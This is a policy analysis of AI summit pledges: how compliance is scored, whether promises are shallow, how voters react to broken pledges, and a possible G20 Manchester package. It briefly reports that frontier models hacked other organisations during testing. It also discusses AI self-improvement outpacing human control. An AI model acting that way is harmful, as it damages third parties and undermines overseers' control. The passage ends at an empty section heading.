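Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored compliance with G7 promises for decades. They select some of each summit's commitments and check what every member has done about them by the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and -1 for failing to comply. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage, so -1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

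This scale can make compliance look better than a simple count would. Suppose five of the seven countries keep a promise fully, one keeps it partly and one does nothing. The average is (5 + 0 - 1) / 7 = 0.57, which converts to 79%, although only 71% of the countries kept the promise fully. If all seven had kept it only partly, the group would score 50%.

Kirton, who leads this research, reports that G7 members averaged 74% compliance with the AI and quantum commitments from their summits, with the United States at 76%. Compliance with the 2025 commitments from Kananaskis, in Canada, was higher at 91%, with the United States at 84%. Governments may have become more reliable, or they may have promised easier things, and the averages don't show which. The G20, which the same university tracks, averages roughly 70% across all subjects.

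Some of this research examines which kinds of commitments are kept more often. In *Making G8 leaders deliver*, Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland (2007) studied the health promises that the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) made between 1996 and 2006. They concluded that leaders should define their promises better, set a one-year deadline and seek the support of the World Health Organization. A deadline gives officials a reason to act before the next summit, and an established organisation has staff who can remind them and help with the work.

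But leaders may be more willing to set a deadline for something nearly finished, or to name an organisation that is already doing the job. Governments would then have kept the promise because it was easy, not because it had a deadline. AI also has no equivalent of the World Health Organization. The network of AI safety institutes comes closest, but it has far less authority and many countries do not belong to it.

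### Would they have done it anyway?

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states usually comply with treaties because many treaties ask them to do little more than they would have done without one. The paper was responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply even when nobody punishes violations. Those scholars had concluded that penalties mattered little, because most violations came from unclear wording or a lack of resources.

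The 1996 paper "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as the difference between what it requires and what a state would otherwise have done. A deeper promise usually requires a state to give up more, so the state gains more by breaking it, and other states need a stronger threat to make it comply. High compliance without penalties may therefore be a sign that the promises were shallow. This matters for AI because most AI pledges carry no formal penalties.

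Suppose three companies each plan to release ten models next year and promise to let an outside evaluator test some of the models before release.

| Company | Would have tested anyway | Promises to test | Actually tests | Promise kept? | Extra tests because of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 6 | No | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 1 |

Company B is the only one that breaks its promise, but it accounts for four of the five extra tests. If the organisers had left B out, compliance would have risen from 67% to 100%, but the pledge would have produced only one extra test. A host that wants a good compliance record therefore has a reason to ask for less.

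Critics made much the same objection to the White House Accord of September 2026. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary, argues that all six signatories already had the four layers of control the Accord asks for, and that several had publicly demanded stricter rules that month. The completion rate for the first nuclear security pledges has a similar weakness, because governments had already finished some of the work they pledged.

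A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful. If competition would have pushed company A to cut its outside tests from eight to five, a promise that kept them at eight would save three tests. A promise's effect depends on what the company would have done without it, not on what it was doing when it signed. Anthropic's decision on pausing suggests that companies may not keep voluntary pledges for long under competitive pressure.

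#### Separating real effects from shallow promises

Researchers can't observe what a company would have done without a pledge, but they can estimate it in several ways. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is a useful test case.

The simplest step is to leave out companies that had already done what they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. Of the other 17 signatories, at most nine (53%) published something new.

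Researchers can then compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's index covers two of these, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and neither has a framework. Both are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework either, so signing made no visible difference among these five companies. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that a company's home country may matter more than whether it signed.

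Timing provides better evidence that the pledge had some effect. More than half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), part of the series that ministers commissioned at Bletchley. xAI's draft appeared on the day the Paris summit opened, probably not by coincidence. The deadline probably at least made some companies publish sooner. Some might still have published later without it, because the European Union and California were preparing rules that would require a framework.

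We learn the most about a promise when it becomes hard to keep. President Carter's Bonn promise on oil prices was hard to keep, and he kept it, although late, despite his closest aides' opposition. A large AI company can easily publish a framework, but pausing while competitors continue could hurt it badly. The leading companies have weakened the harder promise, to pause.

This evidence suggests that the Seoul commitments led some companies to write and publish a framework sooner than they otherwise would have. There is no good evidence that the commitments have made any company hold back a model it would otherwise have developed or released.

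### Does better preparation lead to promises that last?

No published study seems to link how an AI pledge was negotiated to whether the parties kept it. Velasco and colleagues write that regular summits keep participants accountable, and they recommend meetings between summits to track earlier commitments. Both ideas are plausible, but their paper does not measure the effect of either. Monheim's comparison of the Copenhagen and Cancún climate talks is closer to such a study, but it covers why countries reached an agreement in Cancún, not whether they complied with it.

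Careful preparation could raise compliance in two ways. Officials might discover that a ministry lacks the money or legal power to carry out a promise, and fix the problem before their leader signs. Or they might weaken the promise until it requires nothing new. Both would produce the same high compliance rate, so a host should not present that rate as proof that its preparation worked. The risk of weakened promises is greater when the parties write the text themselves, as the AI companies did with the Accord, because they know best which promises would require no change from them.

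To find out which of these happens more often, researchers would need the following for each pledge:

- what each party was already doing before the talks, and what it planned to do next
- the successive drafts, with dates and a record of who asked for each change
- who took part, how long they talked and how much they kept secret
- an independent score of what each party did later, judged against the original wording

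Researchers could compare promises that negotiators weakened with promises they left unchanged, and check whether the weakened ones were kept more often but achieved less. The promises would have to be of similar difficulty, since officials probably spend longest on the hardest subjects. Otherwise, a low compliance rate after long talks might be blamed on poor preparation rather than on the difficulty of the subject.

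There are too few AI pledges for this kind of study, and most of their drafts are still private. The G7 is a better place to start. Britain releases many government files after about 20 years, so some sherpas' papers from the late 1990s and early 2000s should now be open. Researchers could match them with the Toronto compliance scores for the same summits. The results might not apply fully to AI companies, which answer to shareholders instead of voters, but the comparison would at least test whether the way officials negotiate a promise affects whether it is kept.

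For the White House Accord, researchers still have a little time to record what the companies were doing beforehand. The signed accord had no deadlines, but Stan reported that the White House published some on 3 December, the earliest being 31 December 2026. On 6 December, someone could still ask each of the six companies which of the accord's controls it already had. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that, for future pledges, companies report after six months on what they have done and make clear what they would not have done without the pledge. Companies have a reason to exaggerate that difference, so a record from early December 2026 would be more useful than their later recollections.

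## What happens when a summit promises more than it delivers?

A summit can fall short in three ways. The host can raise hopes that the final text doesn't meet. Leaders can announce an agreement that nobody can use yet, because officials have not settled its terms. Or a government or company can make a real commitment and later abandon it. These do different kinds of harm, though commentators tend to call any of them a failed summit.

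### Disappointment, empty announcements and abandoned promises

When a summit falls short of the hopes it raised, the main harm is a loss of public support. Denmark took this risk when it raised hopes before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. Negotiators are less likely to be surprised by a final text with few commitments, because they saw commitments being removed during the talks. Voters, campaigners and researchers see only that the host published less than it advertised, and some of them may conclude that summits are a waste of time.

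An agreement that exists only as an announcement does harm by giving people false reassurance. China confirmed an AI dialogue with the United States in May 2026, but there was no report of official talks until September. A legislator who read the May headlines could reasonably have believed that the two governments were already discussing how to handle dangerous models, and put off other precautions. The false reassurance can last a long time, because the news covers the announcement but usually not the lack of follow-up.

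When someone abandons a real commitment, the people who relied on it lose most. If two countries trade test methods for incident reports and the reports stop after a year, the country that shared its methods cannot take them back. Its officials will probably demand more proof next time, or ask the other side to go first. A company's broken promise can have a similar effect on its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which gave other developers less reason to expect restraint from it.

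The evidence for these harms is uneven. Political scientists have run many experiments on how citizens react to broken promises, and some on how voluntary action by companies affects support for regulation. The loss of trust between negotiators is harder to test, so the case for it relies more on reasoning than on experiments.

### Do voters punish leaders who break their word?

The best-known experiment is in Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Participants in an American opinion survey read about a country that invaded its neighbour while the United States stayed out of the fighting. In one version, the US president had threatened to use force if the invasion went ahead, then did nothing. In the other, he had made no threat. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) reports that disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the version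 with the threat. A similar experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz found a difference of about 22 points.

Tomz found this penalty throughout the population, and especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. The penalty grew as the president escalated the crisis. Preliminary evidence suggested that people cared about the country's or the leader's reputation abroad.

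The result has held up well. In early 2023, researchers ran a version of the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive participants in each country. Leaders lost support for backing down in all seven. But the average effect was only about half as large as in the original, and all seven countries are democracies.

Critics have mostly questioned what the experiment measures. Chaudoin points out that the two presidents differ in more than consistency, because only one of them made a military threat. Even people who don't care whether he kept his word might disapprove of him, doves because he made the threat and hawks because he didn't fight.

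Chaudoin therefore ran a separate experiment on trade in May and June 2012. Participants read arguments for and against new trade barriers, then learned what their leader had decided. For some, the argument against was that the barriers would break an international agreement. This argument lowered approval overall, but people who already supported or opposed free trade reacted much less than those who had no opinion on trade policy. In a follow-up, the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law both influenced people more than inconsistency did.

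A real case suggests the same thing. Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over violence after the 2007 election. Kenya's promise to the court applied equally across the country, but in a January 2012 poll, 82% of people in the Nyanza region were happy that the court was pursuing the politicians, compared with 44% in the Central region. Chaudoin attributes the gap to which politicians each region liked.

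These findings apply only partly to AI summits. Abandoning a promise to share test results is much less dramatic than abandoning a threat of war. Every participant in the experiments also learned of both the promise and the breach, while few voters probably know that governments at Seoul meant to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit, so a leader can hardly lose their support for failing to do so. On the other hand, Chaudoin's result suggests that broken promises matter most to people without firm views, and there may be many of them on a subject as technical as model testing. If AI becomes a partisan issue, fewer people will lack firm views, and leaders may find it easier to break a promise their own supporters never liked.

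AI commitments are also often promises to hold back, such as not releasing a model. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if citizens value consistency, they should punish a leader who breaks a promise not to act as well as one who fails to carry out a threat. Company executives do not face voters, however. Their nearest equivalents are customers, staff, investors and regulators, whom these experiments did not study.

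### Do voluntary pledges weaken support for regulation?

Some experimental evidence suggests that modest commitments can falsely reassure people. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can head off strict environmental rules by adopting milder ones themselves. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

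Officials and activists responded this way too, although they follow the subject more closely than most voters and might be expected to be harder to satisfy. They may have had good reasons, since a voluntary programme that solves most of a problem leaves less for a law to do. The danger is that a weak programme could get the same credit.

Two other studies, published together in 2019, found that companies' announcements can have the opposite effect. When companies said they were changing their practices, public support for a law requiring those practices sometimes rose, depending on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcement alerts people to a problem.

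The two results are compatible because they concern different laws. A voluntary measure may increase support for a law that makes the same measure compulsory but reduce support for one that goes further. If this holds for the White House Accord of September 2026, the companies' promise to hire outside auditors could make a law requiring auditors more popular while weakening demand for the independent testing body that some officials had wanted over the summer.

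None of these experiments was about AI, and the comparison with pollution has limits. Governments have long measured emissions, so officials can judge roughly how much a voluntary programme achieves. They have much less to compare an AI company's safety framework with. This could make the reassuring effect larger, because a modest pledge is harder to recognise as modest. But the effect could be smaller if people distrust AI companies more than they distrust manufacturers.

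The finding about whole industries poses a problem for hosts, who want every leading developer to sign. People may be most easily persuaded that no law is needed when all of them have signed, so a host who gets everyone to sign a weak text should expect to lose some of the political pressure for a stronger one.

### How people judged Paris

Many people called the Paris summit of February 2025 a missed opportunity, but they disagreed about what it had missed. Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted more attention to the risks of artificial general intelligence, keeping democracies in the lead and economic disruption. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, also thought leaders had not taken major risks seriously enough, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

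The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green used the same phrase in *The Paris AI Summit* for nearly the opposite reason. They welcomed the move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, was also less concerned with distant dangers. He told Davies that the statement did too little about existing harms, and he wanted more discussion of poorer countries' access to computing power. No single text could easily have pleased all of these critics, since a stronger passage on catastrophic risk would have made the statement worse in the eyes of some.

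Campaigners were divided as well. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, calling the text vague and unambitious, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, later argued that countries had refused because the statement was weak. His explanation fits some of the reasons Britain gave, but not the American objection to heavy regulation.

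Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Davies that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing without a shared definition, but she was looking forward to the planned observatory on AI's energy use. Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. Their *AI Action Summit in Paris* also credits the summit with bringing AI's environmental harms into international politics. In both cases, the praise was for a specific subject that France had chosen to add.

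According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron also used the summit to present France as Europe's AI leader and to promote investment. The event was somewhat like a trade fair, with a DJ closing the first day and Macron advertising France's plentiful electricity to companies looking for somewhere to build. The summit may well have succeeded in attracting attention and money. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results did not show progress. That may be true, but a good conference could host those conversations without any leaders attending.

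### How people judged New Delhi

India's aims were easier to meet. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, reports that the February 2026 summit drew over 20 heads of state and delegations from more than 100 countries. It counts $250 billion in announced investment, including $110 billion pledged by the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at $200 billion. CPPR treats these promises as signals of optimism, since none of them is binding. As with the trillion-dollar programme at the London G20, the total is hard to judge until someone works out how much of it was new.

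Thirteen AI companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments drafted by the Indian government. The first is to publish anonymised summaries of how people use their systems, to give policymakers better evidence. Outsiders can at least check whether a company publishes anything. Fortune calls the pair "safety commitments", although usage statistics are very different from the risk thresholds that companies accepted at Seoul.

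*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. But India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also spoke of finding collective solutions to AI's risks and putting human safety and dignity first, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. The summit's declaration mentions neither safety nor risk, so people who believed him had some reason to feel let down.

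Human rights campaigners were the harshest critics. In Amnesty International's *India's AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas contrasted the summit's rhetoric with the Indian state's own harmful uses of AI. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) lists Amnesty's main examples as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Amnesty also objected that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules that give people a remedy. It published its criticism the day before India released the declaration, so it was judging the event as a whole more than the final wording.

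Others credited the summit with bringing in more countries but doubted what would follow. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) noted the wider participation but asked what 88 signatures would mean for governance led by poorer countries. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found guiding principles in the declaration but no way to hold anyone to them.

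People who wanted investment, attention or a broader agenda tended to be satisfied with the French and Indian summits, while those who wanted limits on companies or governments were not. A host can make its summit easier to judge by saying beforehand which of these goals it has. France and India both did this to some extent, but the series began as AI safety summits, and many people still judged them as such.

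### Did disappointment change what anyone did next?

Some people who were disappointed by the Paris summit returned for the next one. Amodei attended the New Delhi summit a year after criticising the one in Paris, CPPR notes, and many more countries endorsed the Indian declaration than the French statement. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi. This turnout does not suggest that governments or companies had given up on the series.

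The rank of the delegations is harder to interpret. Vice-President JD Vance spoke for the United States in Paris, while a White House technology adviser led its delegation in New Delhi. The United States liked the New Delhi text much better than the Paris one, so the lower rank may have had little to do with satisfaction. China's delegation was barely visible in New Delhi, but the Chinese New Year is at least as good an explanation as disappointment.

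A forum or law that follows a disappointing summit is not necessarily a response to it. DFRLab hoped that the United Nations' Global Dialogue in Geneva would take on what New Delhi had left out, including measurable indicators and a decision on whether global norms should be binding. But governments had already reaffirmed their commitment to start that dialogue in the Paris statement, a year before the New Delhi summit. Similarly, California's law on safety frameworks took effect eleven months after the Paris summit, but that timing does not show that the summit led to the law.

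There is no evidence here linking disappointment to later behaviour. Stronger evidence would be a minister citing a failed summit as the reason for a national law, or a government no longer sending leaders while similar governments still did. Disappointment could also make a later deal more likely, as it did at Cancún, where fear of a second failure after Copenhagen helped produce one.

### The risk of aiming too low

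A host can avoid disappointing people by promising almost nothing, but this can also draw criticism. The New Delhi declaration promised very little, and Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found it too generic to protect the public.

The best evidence on how high to aim comes from climate policy. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked American adults to imagine that the United States had either joined the Paris climate agreement, which carries no penalties, or stayed out. Participants then compared three policies. Cutting emissions by 25% would cost the average household $32 a month, cutting them by 10% would cost $10, and doing nothing would cost nothing. The first experiment had 2,230 participants, and another, which varied the size of the pledge, had a further 1,248.

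| What the government had pledged | Prefer a 25% cut to no action | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut | Prefer a 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| A 10% cut | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| A 25% cut | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| A 30% cut | 69% | 57% | 71% |

A pledge to cut emissions by 25% turned minority support for the more ambitious policy into a clear majority. A 10% pledge set a standard that the cheaper policy already met, and support for the more ambitious one fell from 36% to 28%. A 30% pledge was less effective than the 25% one, since none of the policies on offer would have met it.

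Tingley and Tomz warn against promising too much or too little and advise governments to pledge what they actually hope to achieve. Their results suggest, though, that promising too little does more harm. When people chose between the stronger and weaker policies, support for the stronger one was 21 points higher after a pledge that promised too much than after no pledge, and 8 points lower after one that promised too little. The modest pledge did better only when the alternative was doing nothing. A host who thinks governments might otherwise do nothing on AI therefore has some reason to accept a weak promise, but one who expects them to act anyway should be more careful.

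Support also depended on cost. When the 25% cut cost $64 a month, a matching pledge raised support for it over the smaller cut from 27% to 63%. At $128 a month, the pledge raised support only to 45%. If AI policy works similarly, a summit promise would make the most political difference for measures that are a moderate burden, such as a few weeks' delay for outside testing, and less difference for a long pause in development.

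There are good reasons to doubt that AI policy works in quite the same way. The experiments covered only Americans and described a policy that raised people's own energy bills, whereas the cost of testing AI models would fall first on a few companies. People also know roughly what a 25% cut means, but may not know whether two weeks is a long time to test a model. That could make the pledge an even stronger reference point, since they would have few others.

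### Practical remedies

Empty announcements are the easiest problem to fix. A host can describe only finished work as agreed and list everything else as still under negotiation. To count as finished, an incident channel between two governments would need at least a named office on each side, a definition of an incident and a successful test call. This approach may lose some of the useful pressure that an early announcement can put on officials to complete the work. A host can keep some of that pressure by publishing a due date for each unfinished item.

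Hosts could also publish a list of what governments failed to agree on. After Paris, they could have stated in one sentence that governments had not produced the proposals on severe risk they had planned at Seoul. The actual statement left readers to notice this themselves. The list could name subjects without revealing who objected, to protect the confidentiality of the talks. Some governments would still resist, because outsiders can often guess who blocked what.

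An experiment suggests that admitting a shortfall can reduce the damage. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz described a future in which the United States had pledged a 25% cut in emissions. They varied how far it kept the pledge, whether foreign countries criticised it and how the government replied. Foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of keeping the promise. This effect shrank substantially, but did not disappear, when the government accepted the criticism and showed contrition, while a defiant reply made little difference.

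The same experiment supports setting a date for a progress report. Criticism worked best when the government had partly kept its pledge, and had little effect when the government had done nothing or had kept its pledge in full. Many AI promises have been partly kept. Reporting that a country has set up an office for AI incidents but has never tested its contact line could therefore be more useful than only sorting promises into kept and broken. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries, so it may not matter much which government raises the issue.

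A report on a fixed date also makes it less risky to start with a modest promise. Tingley and Tomz suggest this is an advantage of the climate agreement's design, in which countries set an initial target and can strengthen it later. An AI summit could ask governments to do the same, as long as the first promise does not become the permanent standard. The review would need to cover both whether each government had kept its promise and what it could now add.

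Someone other than the host should report on whether the summit's promises were kept, because the host has the most to lose from an unfavorable report. The author should judge each promise by its original wording and publish the report a month or two before the next summit. Sherpas would then have time to act on unmet promises, and journalists would know what to ask the leaders when they arrive.

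## Could a package be ready for the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027?

Britain could probably have a small AI package ready for the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. It could include incident reports, shared test methods and technical help for poorer countries, which overlap with things the United States has already accepted. A limit on AI systems that improve themselves is much less likely, although the danger from such systems is the main reason Prime Minister Andy Burnham gives for wanting an agreement. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public draft of the package.

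### What Britain has proposed

Burnham, who took office in July 2026, promised the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). His model was the G20's response to the financial crisis, when countries agreed on principles and each implemented them at home "in a way that was right for them".

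That model should appeal to governments that guard their sovereignty. But every G20 member had a finance ministry in 2009, and far fewer now have a body that can test a frontier model. The main network of government testing institutes includes only eight of the G20's 21 members in their own right.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs what the agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", should cover. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

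- **Human control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Wider benefit.** AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a substantive commitment yet, since they have no dates and no method of checking compliance. That is normal for an opening position, but this one seems to have been rushed. Politico reported in early December, according to a Greek summary by the news site Enikos, that Burnham's team was still working on the four principles over the weekend before the Monday hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. A Labour MP told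 Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham's allies replied that he had thought deeply about the subject, and Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, said the government had discussed an AI-centred presidency before Burnham took over.

Officials planned to raise the four principles in one-to-one conversations at the Florida summit in December, then begin private talks on a wider agreement. They did not expect a separate session on technology there. Some in government plan to start with technical standards that AI companies largely supervise themselves, then seek a formal global agreement on regulation. The United States, China or both would probably resist such an agreement.

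The first stage has the same weakness as the White House Accord, because companies would again judge themselves unless the standards gave outsiders a role.

### The positions Britain has to reconcile

#### The United States and the Carolina Principles

G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers "aim to" apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", and to keep new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. The text does not mention new regulatory bodies or name AI. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the principles in stronger terms, as calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

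British negotiators could use this to argue that an AI system that builds its own successor is exactly such a problem. The principles also support international standards, voluntary cooperation and help for countries with less capacity. In a separate statement, the G20 ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which fairly describes what testing institutes do. Britain could therefore write much of a first draft using phrases that Washington has already approved.

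The American government's position is tougher than the text. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* reported that Washington would press members not to set up AI oversight bodies. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any "globalist" plan to control AI, and his adviser Michael Kratsios opposed new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. But *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported during the Chapel Hill meeting that the administration is divided on AI policy. Some American officials may want what Britain is asking for, just as some at the 1978 Bonn summit wanted what other governments were asking of the United States.

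#### The call by 22 leaders

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call says companies should be required to test models before deployment and should give independent evaluators enough access. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

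The 22 signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, and the president of the European Commission, all from G20 members. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said every G20 member had endorsed the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier. If he was right, these governments support both texts, which they can do consistently because the Carolina Principles allow for "engagement in international discussions". But a government that wants compulsory testing has then accepted a document that leans against it, so its support for either text is weak evidence of what it would insist on in Manchester.

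Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of receiving his message. Leaders who already agree can write a text quickly, but the United States, China, France and Britain did not sign the Norwegian one. Burnham welcomed the initiative the next day, and in November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their efforts could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Burnham as wanting Britain to be an "honest broker". By not signing, Britain may have kept some credibility in Washington for that role.

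#### China

Outsiders have to infer China's aims for Manchester from its officials' earlier remarks on human control of AI, every country's right to develop AI, and "closed, exclusive groupings". China would therefore probably welcome help for poorer countries and a seat in the talks where governments write the standards, but resist standards that an American-led group had already finished.

It may also prefer the UN as a venue. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The G20 is smaller, but both governments already negotiate there every year.

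#### The companies

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit at Evian in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international testing forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, citing anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, adds that Carney agreed the United States could lead but that the meeting produced no binding commitments.

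Amodei has since gone further. His proposals for legislation in November included testing, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The companies have a commercial interest in common standards, which would spare them a different set of tests in each country. This helps Britain because it gives governments something to offer them. But an American-led coalition is about the least attractive arrangement for China.

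### Five items that could go into a package

#### Incident reporting

Countries that use frontier AI without building it would gain most from incident reports, because they depend on foreign companies to tell them when something goes wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. G7 governments discussed incident sharing at Evian, and the United States and China have agreed to build their own channel.

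Companies will worry that reports could embarrass them, lead to lawsuits or give attackers useful details. The US government may also dislike sending reports about American companies to every G20 member, including Russia. Britain could propose sending a short warning to all members and technical details only to the countries at risk. In return for reporting promptly, companies could use a single form that every member accepts and be protected from penalties based on the report itself.

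Test calls can easily show whether each government has named an office that answers within a fixed time, and Britain can publish the results. Checking whether companies report their incidents is harder, because nobody can count the ones they keep to themselves. But when one comes to light some other way, journalists can ask whether the office had received a notice, so concealment would carry some risk.

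#### Common test methods

Two institutes can test the same model for the same danger and get different results because one tried harder or gave the model better tools. Shared methods would reduce this problem, which would mean fewer duplicate tests for companies and results that governments can compare.

This is probably the easiest item for Washington. The United States already belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of AI safety institutes. Britain coordinates it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

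China is not a member, and it is unlikely to adopt methods it did not help write. Britain could offer it a place in a separate G20 working group in return for Chinese institutes running the same tests and publishing how they ran them. Security agencies would object to sharing some tests, since a detailed test for biological weapons skills can teach people what to look for. The group could start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to stop.

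Several institutes could jointly test one openly available model, which would not require any company's permission, and publish how closely their results agreed. This would show whether the promise meant anything. But Andrew Strait, who worked at Britain's AI Security Institute until August, told Politico that full standards would take years to develop.

#### Evaluator access

A good test is of little use to an institute without access to the model. In September, Reuters cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute (*UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, carried by The Business Times). Companies' earlier promises to allow government testing were not legally binding, so Britain could do little except ask again.

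Britain has a stake in this because its influence over AI rests heavily on the institute's expertise. Governments of countries without leading developers would also gain if they could see the results. Developers will object to delays and to exposing trade secrets, and the US government may object to a foreign government examining a model before American officials have finished examining it. Chinese companies are no more likely to admit British or American evaluators.

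Countries could get round this by each naming their own evaluators, who would use the common methods. Governments could then agree to accept one another's results, so that a company would go through one examination instead of five. They could offer companies this benefit in exchange for access, which is why evaluator access belongs in the same package as test methods.

Evaluators could publish a short notice for each major model so that others can check what access they had. The notice would give the dates of the test, the kind of access and whether the evaluators had enough time, but not their findings. If no notice appeared, the public would know that a company had released a model without outside testing.

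#### Limits on self-improving systems

The institute's letter to Burnham was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The institute wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It added that this was highly uncertain, but that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

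The four guardrails address this only indirectly. Human control comes closest, and is probably the easiest for governments to sign because the US and China already use similar words. It is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. A company whose AI agents design, run and judge nearly all its experiments could say that humans were in control because a manager approved the budget.

An actual limit would have to specify what companies may not automate. If the danger is as serious as the institute fears, everyone would gain from such a limit, and cautious companies would gain a little more because they would no longer fall behind competitors by holding back. But Trump and Xi have both resisted calls to slow AI development, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Inspectors would need to see how a company uses its computers and who makes its research decisions, which is far more intrusive than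 testing a finished model. The most obvious thing China would want in exchange is access to chips, which Washington has kept out of its AI talks.

A duty to give notice is more realistic. Companies would tell their own government when AI carried out an agreed share of their research without human direction, and governments would then meet within, say, 30 days. This borrows the 22 leaders' idea of meeting when thresholds are crossed but needs no new UN institution. It would not stop anything by itself, but governments would learn about the change from the developer while they could still respond, provided they had agreed on how to measure AI's share of the research.

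#### Technical help for poorer countries

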